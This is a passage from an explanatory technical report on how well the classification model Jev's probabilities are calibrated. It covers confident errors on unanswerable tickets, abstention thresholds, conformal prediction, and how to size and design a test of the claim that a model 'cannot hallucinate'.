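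Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev on 365 prompts that each stated the probability of an event or gave enough information to calculate it. When asked a plain yes/no question, Jev missed the true probability by 8 percentage points on average. When asked to choose between "True" and "False", it missed by 24 points, usually by giving "True" too high a probability. Islam cites a simpler test, in which someone asked Jev to predict 400 rolls of a fair die. Jev chose 1 every time, gave that answer an average probability of 83%, and was right 19% of the time.

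Porcedda suggests that Jev has a hidden third answer, "I don't know", whose probability disappears when the probabilities of the two visible options have to add up to one. A correction based on this idea halved the average error to 12 points, but Porcedda fitted it to the same questions, so the explanation remains speculative. Still, Jev gave different probabilities for the same event depending on the form of the question, so at least one must be wrong.

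Some inconsistencies can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should add up to one, but across 480 pairs their sum was off by 0.064 on average. In 32 pairs, both probabilities were on the same side of 50%, so software with a 50% cut-off would have accepted both a statement and its negation, or rejected both. A customer could run this check on live data without waiting for outcomes.

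### Questions that the input can't answer

None of these tests quite matches the question about Adam Kalai's birthday, where the model lacked the information it needed. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It uses a program that generates customer support tickets and computes the right answers from stated rules, so the tickets can't have been in any model's training data. For example, a ticket's priority depends on how urgent the problem is, whether the customer is angry, and whether the customer has a premium account.

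They then deleted the account type from the tickets, which left two priority levels equally plausible. A calibrated model would have given each about 50%. Jev gave an average of 89% to the level it rated most likely. Kev, a family of open models that produce the same kind of output, gave theirs between 28% and 51%.

This is the best evidence so far that a model with fixed outputs can do something very like confabulating. Jev returned a specific answer with a high probability, although the ticket didn't contain the fact needed to settle it. Jev was underconfident on the unaltered tickets, and the usual correction, which raises the top probability, would have made its answers to the altered tickets even more misleading.

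Sharma and colleagues also removed the right department from the list of options for 54 tickets. When they offered "none of the above" instead, Jev chose it 56% of the time, while the three Kev models chose it at least 93% of the time. Without that option, Jev's average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.89. Jev did better on CLINC150, a public set of requests to a virtual assistant, where Deußer and colleagues included an option for requests outside the assistant's scope. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of them and put the rest into ordinary categories. Jevals sensibly advises developers to add an "other" option to every list, but these results show that doing so doesn't catch every request that fits no category.

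### A language model with the same options

A developer with access to a language model's probabilities can also restrict the model to a fixed list of answers. Deußer and colleagues gave each option a short code, such as a letter, and limited two open language models to those codes, much as constrained decoding limits a recommender to valid item codes. Like Jev, the restricted language models could not return an invalid answer.

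| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Banking77 | 79.7% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| Calibration error on Banking77 | 0.087 | 0.094 | 0.267 |
| Average calibration error, 33 datasets | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |

Jev was more accurate than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets and more accurate than Gemma on all of them. But its average calibration error was the same as Qwen's, and Gemma's was more than twice as large. All three models had the same output format, so the format can't explain the cases where Jev's probabilities are good.

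Other comparisons are mixed. On ticket priorities, Sharma and colleagues compared each model's calibration error with the error that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. The ratio was 2.2 for Jev, and 1.9 and 25 for two restricted language models. Jev was much more accurate than either. In Li, He and Li's test, Jev was also far more consistent than a restricted Qwen, which rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

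Sharma and colleagues also trained strictly narrow models, using a separate copy of DistilBERT, a small text model, for each question and up to 6,000 generated examples per copy. The copies got every test answer right, including the priorities, on which Jev's median accuracy was 87%. The test tickets came from the same templates as the training tickets, which is the easiest case for a narrow model, so the result doesn't show how DistilBERT would handle a new kind of ticket.

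### Abstention thresholds

Software can pass a case to a person when the model's probability falls below an abstention threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the automatic answers, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases the model answers. Islam found that Jev could handle 58–60% of the banking messages alone, or about 730 of the 1,232, if the target was for 95% of its answers to be correct. It would make up to 36 errors on those messages, compared with about 250 if it answered all of them.

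Error rates at the same coverage can differ widely between datasets. If Jev answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, it would be right 96.3% of the time on Banking77 but only 73.3% of the time on the emotion dataset. Doubtful cases can go to another model instead of a person. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) passed answers with confidence below 0.8 to one of Google's Gemini models. On the median task, the combination scored 0.674 at 56% of the cost of Gemini alone, which scored 0.678.

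A company should choose the threshold on one set of labelled cases and measure the error rate on another, because the threshold that does best on one set will look better there than it is. For rare events, it also needs to measure the error rate among the positive answers. In the crash reports, only 29% of the people Jev flagged as not wearing a seat belt were described that way, but Jev was wrong about only about 0.4% of all the reports because so few mention the subject.

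A threshold based on the harm of each kind of error can fail even when nearly all the model's top answers are right. If missing a phishing email is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, software should flag any email with a phishing risk above 1/21, or 4.8%. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, Jev's top answers about phishing were right about 98% of the time. But it gave 498 of the 500 legitimate emails a risk above 4.8%, so this rule flagged them.

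### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. It needs *n* labelled cases that the model wasn't trained on, and works in three steps:

1. For each labelled case, calculate a score, *s* = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the right answer).
2. Sort the scores. For a permitted miss rate α, take the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it *t*.
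3. For a new case, return every answer whose probability is at least 1 − *t*.

With 99 labelled messages and a miss rate of 10%, *t* is the 90th smallest score. If *t* is 0.93, the set includes every category with a probability of at least 0.07. A message with probabilities of 0.60 for billing, 0.30 for technical support, 0.08 for accounts and 0.02 for sales would get the first three categories.

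The set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. This is because the new message's score is equally likely to fall in any position among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. But a bad model needs large sets to meet the guarantee. In Verne's test, the model gave the right category a probability of zero for 6.2% of messages, so sets that caught 95% of the right answers would have to include categories with zero probability, which means every message would get all 77 categories.

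The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sets contain one answer and the other 200 contain every option. A 90% guarantee allows 100 misses, all of which must be among the 800 single-answer sets, since a set with every option can't miss. As many as 12.5% of the answers that look most certain could therefore be wrong. And if the right answer isn't among the options, no set can contain it.

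Conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the labelled cases and the new ones could be shuffled together without changing any probabilities. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) states this condition for the guarantees of the methods it compares, and *Calibrated interval semantics*, in the documentation for the Calibrated Explanations software package, lists it among the assumptions. Dataset shift violates this assumption. Suppose a bank launches a new card, 20% of its messages are now about the card, and the prediction sets contain the right category for only half of those. If the hit rate for the other messages stays at 90%, the overall rate falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, while the software still reports 90%. The bank can restore the guarantee with newly labelled messages, which might take a few days.

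### Designing a better test

To test whether Jev's confident answers can be trusted, the bank should first write down the exact claim, for example that when Jev gives a category a probability of at least 0.99, the category is wrong at most once in 1,000 times. It should also fix the model version, the list of options and the wording of the question. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, Jev's accuracy ranged from 71% to 95% depending on how the same priority rule was worded.

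A confident error would then be an answer at 0.99 or above that contradicts the label two people agreed on without seeing it. The bank needs this much care because labelling mistakes could easily outnumber the confident errors. The people who labelled the crash reports agreed on 99.0% of their judgments, which is excellent, but the same rate would still mean 30 disagreements in 3,000 cases.

The messages should be a random sample of the bank's own, including misspelled ones and those in other languages if Jev will have to handle them. Public datasets are a poor substitute because the model may have trained on them. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev did better on the calculation-heavy questions in the exam benchmark MMLU than on the rest (94.3% against 91.3%), although it supposedly can't do arithmetic. Both open language models did worse on the calculation-heavy questions than on the rest.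 Deußer and colleagues consider training on MMLU questions the most plausible explanation for Jev's result, though they couldn't confirm it.

A second sample should contain deliberately hard cases, such as messages about products that don't exist yet, messages with an essential fact removed, and questions to which no option applies. The bank should report these results separately, because a combined error rate would depend on how many hard cases it chose to include.

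A sufficient test should also report coverage next to the error rate, since a model that never states a probability of 0.99 will never make a confident error by this definition. It should be repeated on new messages after a few months and after every update. Sharma and colleagues sent Jev the same 200 items at the start of each session to check whether the model had changed. This precaution takes little effort, but it can't detect a change in what customers write about.

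### How many cases?

If the true rate of confident errors is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent confident answers is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For *r* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this is 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. Finding no errors in 3,000 such answers therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*.

Only confident answers count towards the 3,000. If 41% of the answers are confident, as with Verne's answers at 1.0, the bank needs about 7,300 messages. The messages must also be independent, because 200 complaints about the same outage provide much less evidence than 200 unrelated messages. The result would apply only to that bank's messages, in that period, with that version and wording.

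Refuting the claim takes far less work. At the error rate in Verne's test, 120 confident answers would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Verne's 13 or so errors already contradict a limit of one error in 1,000 answers at a confidence of 1.0, since that rate would produce about half an error on average in 505 answers. The limit could hold only if nearly all of the 13 were labelling mistakes.

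A good model could easily fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate were 0.05%, half the permitted limit, it would still have a 78% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 answers. With 10,000 confident answers, the bank could accept up to four errors and still conclude that the rate is below 0.1%. The same model would pass that test only 44% of the time, so the bank would need an even larger sample to pass such a model reliably.

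### What would count for and against

The claim that Jev returns only permitted values follows from its design, so it doesn't need this kind of test. The other readings of "cannot hallucinate" do:

| Reading | Evidence for | Evidence against | Results for Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never names something that doesn't exist or apply | Chooses "none of these" whenever no option fits | Chooses an ordinary option instead | Chose "none" in 56% of such cases in one test and 78% in another |
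| Never wrong | No sample can prove it | One error | False |
| Never wrong with high confidence | A large sample without errors, which only limits the rate | One verified confident error | Almost certainly false |
| Confident errors are as rare as stated | Error rates match the probabilities in each important group, and again months later | Clearly more errors than stated | True on some tasks, false on others |
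| Same answer each time | Identical outputs over many repeats of a fixed version | Any difference | False for the exact probabilities |

Li and colleagues sent every question twice and got slightly different probabilities, and Porcedda averaged ten runs per question because of this variation. The variation is a little surprising, because a fixed list of options doesn't require randomness. The differences are small and would rarely change Jev's top answer, but they could move a case across an abstention threshold, so that the software handles a message automatically on one run and sends it to a person on the next.
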